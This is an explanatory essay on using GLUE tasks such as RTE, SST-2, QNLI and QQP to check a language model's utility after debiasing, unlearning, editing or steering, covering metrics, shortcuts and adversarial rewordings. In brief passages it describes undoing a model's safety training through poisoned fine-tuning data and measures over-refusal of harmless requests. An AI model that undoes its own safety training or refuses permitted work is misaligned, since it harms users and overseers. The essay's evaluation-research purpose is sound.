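# The GLUE benchmark as a check on language ability after a model has been changed for safety

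## What is GLUE, and why is it run on models changed for safety?

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English-language tests for software that processes text. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in 2018. Each test gives the software one sentence or a pair of sentences. In eight of the tests, the software returns a label, which might indicate whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. In the other test, it returns a number.

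GLUE's creators wanted to measure progress in language understanding. Researchers now also use the benchmark when they change a language model to make it less harmful, less biased or less likely to reveal sensitive information. They often run some of the nine tasks before and after the change, and offer the scores as evidence that the model still works. Such a change, whether to the model, its training or its inference (the running of the finished model), is called a *safety intervention*. *Utility* is how well the model still does useful work that the intervention was not meant to affect, and a *utility check* compares test scores from before and after the intervention to see whether utility fell.

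*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) introduces HEIMAT, a method for reducing stereotypes in a language model through further training. Such training can damage what a model already does well, so the paper compares scores on all nine GLUE tasks before and after HEIMAT. BERT, a small language model from 2018, averaged 79.24 before and 79.09 after.

### What the benchmark was built for

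In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) complained that most language-understanding systems handled a single task and struggled with text unlike their training data. They wanted a test that would favor models that carry knowledge from one task to another, and chose nine datasets of very different sizes for this purpose. Some have hundreds of thousands of training examples and others have a few thousand or a few hundred, so a system that learns every task from scratch should do badly on the small ones. They drew all nine from existing datasets that the field already regarded as challenging, and recast some into a common sentence-pair form.

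| Task | What the model must judge | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,551 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,668 | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the site Quora mean the same | 363,846 | Accuracy and F1 |
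| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 5,749 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,702 | Accuracy, on familiar and unfamiliar genres |
| QNLI | Whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | 104,743 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2,490 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence follows when a noun replaces its pronoun | 635 | Accuracy |

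One sentence *entails* another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. Natural language inference, the "NLI" in several of the names, is the task of detecting entailment. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. The training sizes come from the copy of GLUE hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and datasets. The 2018 paper lists about 7,000 training examples for STS-B, which is roughly the total of the training and validation splits.

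To enter the public leaderboard, a team ran its system on the test sentences and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored them. The correct test labels for four of the tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) had never been public, and the site accepted only two submissions a day from each user, which made it hard to tune a system against the hidden answers. The site ranked systems by a *macro-average*, the unweighted mean of the task scores, after averaging the metrics for any task that had two. RTE, with 2,490 training examples, therefore counts as much toward the total as QQP, with 363,846.

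The strongest baseline in the 2018 paper had a macro-average of 70.0. It scored 90.4 on SST-2, 58.9 on RTE and 33.6 on CoLA. The average also included 65.1 on WNLI, the score a system gets by always giving the more common answer. None of the baselines could beat that score, so Wang and colleagues entered it for all of them.

They also built a diagnostic set of about 1,100 sentence pairs by hand and tagged each pair with the linguistic phenomenon it tests. One pair tests double negation. Anyone who has never seen a hummingbird has also never seen one that was not flying, but the reverse does not follow. The system that averaged 70.0 on the nine tasks scored 22 on these pairs, where 100 is perfect agreement with the correct labels. Six human annotators averaged 80. Wang and colleagues offered the set "not as a benchmark" but as a tool for analysing errors, because hand-picked examples do not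 represent any natural mix of text. The set does not count toward the headline GLUE score, although it examines a model's understanding more closely than the rest of GLUE does.

The GLUE leaderboard was useful for only a short time. A little over a year after the release, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that systems had passed the level of non-expert humans on GLUE, and offered a harder set of tasks in its place. The GLUE datasets remained easy to use, though, and a utility check doesn't need the leaderboard, because every task also has a validation split with public labels. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025), for instance, reports before-and-after results for BERT on those splits.

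### The safety interventions

GLUE tasks turn up in research on several quite different ways of changing a model.

- Debiasing changes a model to reduce social stereotypes in its representations or its output.
- Training on human preferences shows a model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and adjusts the model so that answers of the preferred kind become more probable.
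- Model editing changes selected weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to alter specific facts or behaviours without general retraining. In the dominant approach, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the editor first locates the weights most responsible for a fact and then overwrites it with a small, targeted update.
- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define its aim as removing the target's influence "while preserving other capabilities", which puts the utility check into the definition itself.
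- Defences against harmful fine-tuning address a weakness of services that let customers *fine-tune* a model, meaning train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. A customer who slips harmful examples into that dataset can undo the model's safety training, and the defence tries to prevent this while still letting the customer's legitimate task succeed.
- Steering usually leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs, to push the output towards refusal or some other behaviour.

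Most editing research aims to correct outdated or wrong facts and has no safety purpose. It is still relevant here because researchers have also used edits to remove stereotypes. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) compares its own method with one such editing method, BiasEdit, and reports that BiasEdit noticeably worsened the models' general language modelling.

All of these interventions act on parts of the model that it also uses for everything else, so they can severely damage its other abilities. *FineSteer* (2026) compares several steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The unmodified model solved 87% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. It solved 16% under BiPO, which steers on every prompt, harmful or not. A safety result for that model would mean little alone, since a model that can barely answer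 anything will also fail to answer harmful requests.

### The argument behind a utility check

Papers seldom spell out why an unchanged GLUE score should reassure anyone. The reasoning seems to be the following.

1. The tasks have nothing to do with the harm that the intervention targets. *SEDATE* (2026), which intervenes on a small set of neurons to reduce aggressive output, says this outright: it picks five benchmarks "unrelated to safety", MNLI among them. For GLUE the premise looks mostly sound, and the later sections largely grant it.
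2. The tasks draw on general language ability. This is open to doubt if a model can reach the right label through a surface cue, or if it has just trained on the same task. The sections on what a high score fails to prove and on SST-2 accuracy test it.
3. Broad damage to that ability would lower the scores. The section on editing and unlearning has the best evidence in favour, and the section on the kinds of damage these tasks miss has the evidence against.
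4. The scores did not fall. This sounds like plain observation, but it depends on how the researcher extracts an answer from the model and on how much scores vary by chance. Each of those has its own section.
5. So the ability is intact.

Even if all four premises hold, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. If broad damage would lower the scores, and the scores did not fall, then the change did no broad damage. It could still have caused narrow damage, or harmed abilities that the nine tasks never use, such as writing a coherent page or following a user's instructions.

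Published conclusions often go further than the results support. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) carefully debiased each model ten times with different random seeds and ran a significance test on the results, but the only GLUE task it used was SST-2. It found no significant difference (p = 0.567 in its he/she experiment) and concluded that debiasing causes no degradation "in model performance". It chose SST-2 because the task gives a straightforward measurement "without involving complex linguistic reasoning". That makes the task convenient, but it doesn't justify treating SST-2 as a stand-in for everything the model does.

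*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also draws a broad conclusion from narrow tests. It tracks performance on sentiment classification and a sample of 200 exam questions over 10,000 edits, and credits its method with preserving the model's "original language understanding capabilities". The tests do detect collapse, since several rival methods fell to near-random performance, but it is much less clear whether they would detect subtler damage.

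### Why researchers choose GLUE

GLUE is appealing partly because its answers are labels from a short fixed list, so scoring takes no judgement. *Antibody* (2026), a defence against harmful fine-tuning, reports results on four datasets, including SST-2, a GLUE task, and AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. For SST-2, a response counts as correct if it matches the "positive" or "negative" label in the answer key. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges whether each response beats a reference answer, and the paper uses only 105 of the instructions. Matching strings is nearly free and avoids the expense and errors of a human or model judge.

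Low compute matters most when researchers test a model repeatedly. Researchers who study editing want to know when a model starts to break down, so they test it at intervals during a long series of edits. Suresh and Hariharan evaluate after every 1,000 edits up to 10,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tracks five GLUE tasks up to 30,000 edits. *FABLE* (2026) saves compute in a different way, by drawing five items from each of five tasks for each edit, 25 in total. A single sample that small provides very little information, and only the average over many edits could be very informative.

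The software for running GLUE is already available as well. Hugging Face offers all nine tasks as one download of about a gigabyte, and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also packages them. There is a standard training script, which the gender-bias study just described used with its default settings (batches of 32, three passes through the data). For larger models, *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* used LM Evaluation Harness, a common testing package, to run most of the GLUE tasks on two Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. It also ran several newer benchmarks through the same package with little extra work, so convenience is a better explanation for the continued use of GLUE than for the use of GLUE alone.

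Researchers also use GLUE to show that a new method compares well with older ones, which is easiest when everyone reports the same tasks. As a result, they often inherit a list of tasks instead of choosing one. The clearest example is from model editing. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a method that selects which layers to edit for each new fact. They test general ability on what they call six GLUE tasks, which they say they chose following two earlier papers. The six are SST (their name for SST-2), MRPC, RTE, CoLA, NLI and MMLU.

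MMLU is a separate multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, not a GLUE task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented it in 2021. Yet *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) lists the same six tasks under GLUE, and Suresh and Hariharan give the same list when they describe what the original AlphaEdit experiments measured. Research groups choosing six GLUE tasks independently would not all have included MMLU. The list probably spread from *AlphaEdit* (2024), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, which is one of the two papers that HiEdit follows.

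Other papers have shortened or corrected the list. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) says it is "following this common practice" but counts five GLUE tasks and treats MMLU separately. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) does the same and adds tests of mathematics and programming. The geometry-aware editing paper cites Fang and colleagues for its choice and keeps only SST and MMLU. *MetaKE* (2026) runs all six and, unusually, gives a reason for most of them. For example, it includes CoLA because the task depends on fine points of syntax that an edit might disturb.

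Reusing a task list from earlier work helps readers compare methods, though less than it seems. HiEdit and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* report F1 on every task, and the latter replaces the usual CoLA metric to keep all the tasks on one scale. *MetaKE* keeps Matthews correlation for CoLA, so its CoLA figures cannot be compared directly with theirs. None of the editing lists includes QNLI or QQP, which have far larger validation splits than RTE and so would give steadier measurements.

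### Other utility tests, and whether developers still use GLUE

Research on model editing and debiasing still routinely uses GLUE tasks, and SST-2 is still a standard dataset in work on harmful fine-tuning, such as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). Elsewhere, other tests have largely replaced GLUE, most commonly MMLU. *TRACE* (2026), a patch that restores safety after further training, uses MMLU as its only check of general utility and reports a drop from 68.30 to 67.97. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version.

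Papers on preference training, and on safety training more broadly, tend to combine several tests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) checks two preference-training methods on MMLU, ARC (school science questions), GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular falsehoods. It also uses XSTest to measure *over-refusal*, which is declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) uses GSM8K, TruthfulQA and two sets of programming problems. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) calculates a single figure by subtracting the over-refusal rate from the mean of the ARC, TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores. *FineSteer* takes its utility tests from an earlier steering paper.

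The newer tests cover more ground than GLUE, but they do not all satisfy the first premise of the argument. Truthfulness is close to what safety training is meant to improve, so a gain on TruthfulQA can hide losses on other tests when the scores are averaged. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) fine-tunes models for safety, including Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google. That model's TruthfulQA score rose by 9.14 points, its ARC score did not change, and its scores on the other three tests fell by between 1.50 and 2.25 points. The mean change across all five tests is a gain of about 0.7 points, but without TruthfulQA it is a loss of about 1.4. GLUE tasks such as QQP have a modest advantage because safety methods are unlikely to be designed to raise scores on them.

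Unlearning researchers have criticized multiple-choice checks most openly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) keeps MMLU "mainly for backward comparability" and advises against using it to measure utility, because it does not measure how the model performs in conversation. The paper prefers to have a judge model compare answers from the original and altered models, where a win rate near 0.5 means that quality held steady. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that developers should accept an unlearning method only if performance on their internal tasks stays stable.

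The companies that build the largest models seem to have stopped using GLUE. Codesota's *GLUE & SuperGLUE* page, which tracks benchmark results, describes both benchmarks as "effectively retired since late 2022", with no leading model submitted since, and names MMLU, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and HELM as the replacements. This is an aggregator's reading of the leaderboards, so it is weaker evidence than the developers' own reports would be, and some developers may still run GLUE tasks internally.

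## What do RTE, SST-2, QNLI and QQP ask a model to do?

Using GLUE as a utility check assumes that its tasks draw on general language ability. Whether they do depends on what each dataset contains. Safety research commonly uses RTE, SST-2, QNLI and QQP. In each task, the model reads one or two short pieces of text and picks one of two labels, but the tasks differ a lot in how much understanding it takes to choose correctly.

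| Task | Labels | Training | Validation | Test | Class balance | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Entailment, not entailment | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | Roughly even | Accuracy |
| SST-2 | Positive, negative | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | Roughly even | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Entailment, not entailment | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | Even by design | Accuracy |
| QQP | Duplicate, not duplicate | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | 63% not duplicates | Accuracy and F1 |

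The dataset sizes come from Hugging Face's dataset card, *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*. The class balance comes from Wang and colleagues, who describe a task as balanced unless they say otherwise. The validation column is the important one for most utility checks. RTE has so few validation items that one answer changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

### RTE: does one text entail another?

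RTE stands for Recognizing Textual Entailment, a series of research competitions that began in 2005. Wang and colleagues merged the data from the first, second, third and fifth. They left out the fourth because its data was not public, and the sixth and seventh because they did not fit the usual format.

In RTE, the model reads a text and a hypothesis, which is usually shorter, and judges whether the text entails the hypothesis. The standard is what a person would normally infer, which is looser than strict logic. One text in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could have been wounded in the shootout and died the following year, but the correct label is still "true" because nobody would read the text that way. Giampiccolo, Magnini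 and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, also let annotators assume everyday knowledge, such as that a country's prime minister is one of its citizens.

Annotators built the pairs to imitate real software tasks. For question answering, they took a question and a passage that a system had returned, then combined the question with a candidate answer to make a statement. For example, "How high is Mount Everest?" became "Mount Everest is 8848m high", which the passage might or might not support. Other pairs imitated web search, summarization, machine translation and the extraction of facts from news stories. Most of the text is news, with some Wikipedia.

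The RTE organizers discarded many pairs. In the first competition, a second judge labelled every pair without seeing its original context and agreed with the first judge about 80% of the time. The organizers dropped the pairs the judges disagreed on and then another 13% or so that looked controversial, about a third of the original pairs in total. In the third competition, three people judged each pair. Giampiccolo and colleagues removed 19.2% of the test pairs over disagreements and then 9.4% of the remainder.

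The labels left after filtering seem fairly reliable. PASCAL reports that one participating team relabelled the whole first test set by hand and matched 95% of the official answers. This also suggests that a perfect score is not a realistic target, at least on that part of the data. However, because of the filtering, RTE contains few of the borderline inferences on which sensible readers differ.

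The fifth competition used three labels, which FBK, a research institute in Trento, lists as entailment, contradiction and unknown. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues merged contradiction and unknown into "not entailment" wherever a source dataset had three labels. An invented example of a text is "Maria Lopez, who runs a bakery in Leeds, won the regional prize on Friday."

- "A Leeds baker won a prize" gets the label *entailment*.
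- "Maria Lopez has won the prize before" gets *not entailment*, because the text leaves it open.
- "Nobody won the regional prize" gets *not entailment* too, because the text contradicts it.

A model that can no longer tell an unsupported claim from a false one therefore loses nothing on RTE.

The best evidence on how much inference RTE needs is a manual analysis of the test set from the first competition. Researchers at Microsoft judged what an ideal system would need for each pair, and found that grammar alone would settle 37% of the examples, and grammar plus a thesaurus 49%. The rest presumably need some knowledge of the world or a step of reasoning. A simple program that only measured how many words the two texts shared got 56.8% right, where guessing gets 50%. These results are decent evidence that RTE draws on more than word matching, though they cover only one of its four source datasets.

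### SST-2: is a film review positive or negative?

SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews that people labelled for sentiment. Two invented examples are "A warm, sharply written film that earns every laugh", which is positive, and "Two hours of noise in search of a plot", which is negative.

Some SST-2 training items are fragments, although Wang and colleagues describe the labels as sentence-level. The sample on the Hugging Face card is "hide new secretions from the parental units", with the label *negative*. It is hard to see how anyone would work out the sentiment without the rest of the review.

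SST-2 tests whether a model can recognise the tone of an opinion. In many sentences, a word or two such as "tedious" or "delightful" is enough to show the tone. Others require some understanding of grammar. For example, "At no point is this film in danger of being dull" is praise, even though it contains "danger" and "dull". Unlike the other three tasks, SST-2 never requires the model to relate one statement to another.

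Wang and colleagues distinguished GLUE from SentEval, an earlier collection of tests, partly by noting that many of SentEval's tasks are closely related to sentiment analysis. SST-2 is the only such task among GLUE's nine, so a utility check that uses only SST-2 loses GLUE's variety.

### QNLI: does this sentence answer the question?

QNLI is converted from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD item has a Wikipedia paragraph and an annotator's question about it, and one sentence in the paragraph contains the answer. Wang and colleagues paired each question with each sentence in its paragraph, and the model has to judge whether that sentence contains the answer.

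The label for "yes" is *entailment*, which is best read as "this sentence answers the question", since a question isn't a claim that could follow from anything. For the invented question "Which river runs through the town?", the sentence "The Wye passes the castle and then the market square in the centre of town" gets *entailment*, and "The river floods the town about once a decade" gets *not entailment*.

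A model could attempt a naive version of QNLI by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Wang and colleagues made this shortcut less effective in two ways. They discarded pairs with little word overlap, which would have been easy negatives. They also used a rough similarity measure to select questions whose most similar sentence was not the answer, and an equal number where it was the answer but another sentence was almost as similar. This selection also balanced the classes.

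The sample on the Hugging Face card is one of the resulting negatives. The question is when the third Digimon series began, and the sentence compares the tone of Digimon Tamers with that of other seasons but gives no date. To reject it, the model has to detect that "when" calls for a time and that the sentence doesn't supply one. QNLI is easier than SQuAD in that the model doesn't have to pick out the exact words of the answer, but harder in that the answer may be missing, whereas a SQuAD paragraph always contains it.

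QNLI has had two releases. According to a footnote by Wang and colleagues, a flaw in the first let systems solve it as an easier task, and the second fixed this. Wang and colleagues don't describe the easier task. QNLI scores in papers from around 2018 may not be comparable unless the papers used the same release, since a high score on the first may have come from the flaw.

### QQP: do two questions mean the same thing?

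Quora is a website where people post questions for other users to answer. The same question often appears in different words, so the company released QQP (Quora Question Pairs), a dataset for developing software that can spot the repeats. *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives the example of "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a reworded version of it. According to Explosion, a software company, the labels record whether two questions ask for the same information.

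To take an invented example, "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and "What removes red wine stains from carpet?" are duplicates. If the second question were about a silk shirt, they would not be duplicates, because the advice would differ.

QQP's class balance is partly a result of how Quora sampled the questions. In a release note reproduced by the data platform Baselight, Quora says its first sample had far more duplicate pairs than non-duplicates, so it added more non-duplicates. Some of these were pairs of "related questions", which cover similar topics but don't mean the same thing. Quora also warns that the questions are not representative of those on its site. The 63% share of non-duplicates in GLUE is therefore not an estimate of how often pairs of questions on Quora differ in meaning.

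It is less clear how much understanding QQP requires. Explosion points out that no single word can tell you whether two questions are duplicates, but all the words together may be nearly enough. Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019) tried a range of models in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, and the best was a simple network that ignores word order. Among the GLUE baselines, the models that read words in order did better, so the result probably depends on the set-up. Sharma and colleagues also found that some of the labels were subjective, and even the best model will lose points on those.

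### Accuracy and F1 when the classes are uneven

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, works well when the classes are about the same size. QQP's classes are uneven, so accuracy can make a useless model look better than it is, which is why GLUE also reports F1.

To calculate F1, one label has to count as "yes". For QQP this is *duplicate*. Let TP be the number of duplicates that the model correctly identifies, FP the number of non-duplicates that it wrongly calls duplicates, and FN the number of duplicates that it misses. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of its "yes" answers that are right. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real duplicates that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low, and it simplifies to

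$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Now take 1,000 QQP pairs, of which 630 are not duplicates and 370 are. Four models might score as follows.

| Model | TP | FP | FN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not duplicate" | 0 | 0 | 370 | 63% | 0 |
| Always answers "duplicate" | 370 | 630 | 0 | 37% | 0.54 |
| A fairly good model | 300 | 100 | 70 | 83% | 0.78 |
| The same model, now reluctant to say "duplicate" | 200 | 30 | 170 | 80% | 0.67 |

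Neither of the first two models has learned anything, yet the first gets 63% accuracy with an F1 of 0 on duplicates, and the second gets an F1 of 0.54, so either metric can mislead on its own. The last two rows are closer to what a utility check might encounter. If an intervention makes the model less likely to answer "duplicate", accuracy can fall by three points while F1 falls by eleven, so reporting only accuracy would make the change look minor.

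F1 is harder to interpret on the balanced tasks, where GLUE uses accuracy but some model-editing papers report F1. On an even split, a model that answers "yes" to everything has an F1 of 0.67. PASCAL notes that no system in the first RTE competition did significantly better than that. F1 also depends on which label counts as "yes". In the Hugging Face copy of GLUE, the code 1 means *duplicate* in QQP but *not entailment* in RTE and QNLI. If a script treats 1 as "yes" everywhere, a broken model that answers *entailment* to every RTE item will get an F1 of 0, while an equally broken one that always answers *not entailment* will get about 0.67. Researchers can avoid this by averaging F1 over both labels or by reporting accuracy.

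Wang and colleagues observe that labels in the QQP test set are distributed differently from those in the training set. They don't give the proportions, but their results allow an estimate. Their strongest baseline had an accuracy of 84.6 and an F1 of 79.6 on the validation split, and 84.3 and 63.1 on the test set. The test accuracy means that false positives and false negatives together make up 15.7% of the pairs. With an F1 of 63.1, true positives must then make up about 13.4%. False negatives can't exceed 15.7%, so between roughly 13% and 29% of the test pairs are duplicates, compared with 37% in the public data. A model that always answered "not duplicate" would get at least 71% accuracy on the test set. Because the label distributions differ, QQP scores from the validation split aren't comparable with those from the old leaderboard.

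### What the 2018 baselines suggest about difficulty

One baseline in the GLUE paper is useful for comparing the tasks because it is so crude. It represents each word as a *word vector*, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. It averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, and a small classifier learns to predict the label from the averages. Averaging discards word order, so "How do I convert Word to PDF?" and "How do I convert PDF to Word?" have the same average.

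| Task | Always giving the more common answer | Averaged word vectors | Strongest overall baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | About 50 | 80.0 | 90.4 |
| QQP (accuracy) | At least 71 | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| QQP (F1) | 0 | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | About 50 | 72.1 | 79.8 |
| RTE (accuracy) | About 50 | 54.1 | 58.9 |

These are test-set scores. The first column is not from the paper; it follows from the class balance.

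A baseline that averages word vectors, and so cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", was right four times out of five on SST-2. Its 72.1 on QNLI is more surprising, because Wang and colleagues had used a similar average to select the confusing cases. My best guess is that the classifier used cues such as a number in the sentence when the question begins with "when", but the paper doesn't examine this. The baseline's 79.1 on QQP is less impressive than its similar score on SST-2, because a constant answer would score at most eight points lower.

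On RTE, averaged word vectors scored barely better than chance, as did nearly all the other baselines. The highest RTE score of any baseline was 59.2. The strongest baseline trained on all nine tasks at once and scored 58.9 on RTE, whereas the same design trained on RTE alone scored 50.4. The equivalent gain was 3.1 points on QNLI and 0.2 on SST-2, while QQP accuracy fell by 2.2. This suggests that a model can't learn much about entailment from RTE's 2,490 training examples and has to get that ability from other training. Part of the gain may come from MNLI, another entailment task with nearly 400,000 examples. Still, this dependence on other training makes RTE a better candidate than SST-2 for detecting damage to what a model already knew, although its tiny validation split is a drawback.

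Today's models are far stronger than any of these baselines, so the scores in the table are out of date. The column for averaged word vectors is still more useful than the others because it depends mostly on the data. It shows the score that a system can at least reach on each task while ignoring word order.

### What the four tasks have in common

All four tasks are in English, and the input is usually a sentence or two. The main exceptions are in RTE, where Giampiccolo and colleagues added some texts of up to a paragraph. About 17% of the texts in their test set were longer than 270 bytes, or roughly 45 words.

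In all four tasks, the model chooses between two labels and doesn't have to write anything. It can be right half the time by luck on RTE, SST-2 and QNLI, and more often than that on QQP if it favours the more common answer.

The tasks also involve little multi-step work. Some RTE pairs take an inference or two, but the tasks don't require the model to carry out a calculation or follow a plan, and each item is independent of the last. They mostly call for everyday knowledge. Even when a specialist term appears, the model can often ignore it. For example, one QQP training pair on the Hugging Face card consists of a question about life as a maths student and a question about preparing for "jlpt5", a level of a Japanese-language exam. A reader who has never heard of the exam can still see that the two questions are different.

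## What does a high score on these tasks fail to prove?

A model can label a pair of sentences correctly without understanding either one. It might rely on a surface cue that usually goes with that label, or it might have been trained on thousands of similar items. The items may also be so easy that almost any decent model gets them right. These possibilities weaken the second premise of a utility check, that the tasks draw on general language ability. Some of them matter much less when a researcher only compares a model with an earlier version of itself.

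### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a surface cue that lets a model predict the label without the ability the task is meant to test. The best-known one in entailment tasks is word overlap, where a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the text. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three versions of this shortcut, illustrated below with invented examples.

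- *Lexical overlap*: the model assumes that a text entails any hypothesis built from its words. This fails for "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse".
- *Subsequence*: the model assumes that a text entails any unbroken run of its words. "The nurse behind the pilot laughed" contains "the pilot laughed", but it was the nurse who laughed.
- *Constituent*: the model assumes that a text entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. "If the nurse left, the pilot slept" contains "the nurse left", but doesn't tell us whether she did.

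Training on MNLI, the largest entailment task in GLUE, strongly encourages a model to learn these rules. In the training data, 2,158 examples fit the lexical-overlap rule and only 261 break it. About half of the exceptions (133) have a negation in the text that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model can get those right with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first.

To test whether models learn the rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis always reuses words from the text, but it follows from the text in only half of the pairs. A model that relies on word overlap will therefore get nearly all of that half right and nearly all of the other half wrong.

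All four models trained on MNLI behaved this way. BERT did best, with 84% on MNLI and at least 95% on the HANS items where the shortcut gives the right answer. Where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents, while random guessing would score 50%. The items are somewhat hard for people too, but crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the shortcut was right or wrong, so the shortcut probably wasn't what misled them.

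McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model. When they added 30,000 HANS-style examples to MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. Some of this gain probably came from learning the templates, because BERT still failed completely on certain sentence types that they had held back from training. Its MNLI score barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so MNLI scores alone would not have revealed the difference between the two versions of BERT.

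HANS is weaker evidence about RTE, because counting shared words worked little better than guessing on the first RTE test set. The main risk is that a model may learn to rely on shared words from MNLI or similar data and then do the same on RTE.

A model can also use cues in the hypothesis alone. In standard entailment datasets, "not" is common in hypotheses that contradict the text, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" when the word appears. McCoy and colleagues cite two 2018 papers, one led by Adam Poliak and the other by Suchin Gururangan, which found that a model can do far better than chance on such datasets without the text. A researcher can easily check for this by deleting the text from every RTE item and seeing whether accuracy stays above 50%.

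QQP also has an overlap problem. It contains about 400,000 question pairs, but only about 1,000 of them use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are duplicates. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model that word order matters. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) supplied the missing cases by swapping words within real Quora questions, for example changing "Can a bad person become good?" to "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged whether each pair meant the same thing, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. About 31% of the 12,665 pairs from Quora are duplicates.

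After training on QQP, BERT scored 90.5% on it but 33.5% on the Quora pairs in PAWS. A model that always answered "duplicate" would get about 31% on those pairs, so BERT seems to have labeled nearly every pair that shared the same words as a duplicate. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT scored 85.0% on PAWS and still scored 90.5% on QQP.

Newer models do better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, without giving it any examples. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. BERT, which they fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% and 52%, and answered "entailment" on about 95% of HANS items. On HANS, GPT-4o was a little ahead of the 2019 crowd workers but far behind the linguists. The strongest models of 2026 may have closed that gap, but safety researchers often work with much smaller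 open models, and GPT-4o's result is weak evidence of how well those would do.

Some evidence also suggests that overlap still helps large models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) compared inference pairs that contain metaphors with paraphrased versions that share fewer words. The models did better on the originals in most cases. This is only a correlation, and longer sentences also went with lower scores, so overlap may not fully explain the difference.

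### Small changes in wording

Even without a clear shortcut, a model's success may depend on the exact wording of the test items. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Some attacks change single words, by substituting a synonym or by turning "foolish" into "fo01ish". Others rearrange a sentence's grammar, or add a random web address or a pointless phrase such as "and true is true". The benchmark also includes items that people wrote to confuse models.

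The automatic attacks started from GLUE's validation items and searched for changes that would fool three models based on BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. A changed item was kept only if it fooled all three models and stayed close to the original. Five annotators then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label. The finished test set has 4,978 items.

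| Model | SST-2 | RTE | QNLI | QQP (accuracy) | Average, altered items | Average, ordinary GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 33.0 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 85.8 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 58.6 | 23.0 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 41.7 | 93.2 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 57.9 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 92.7 |

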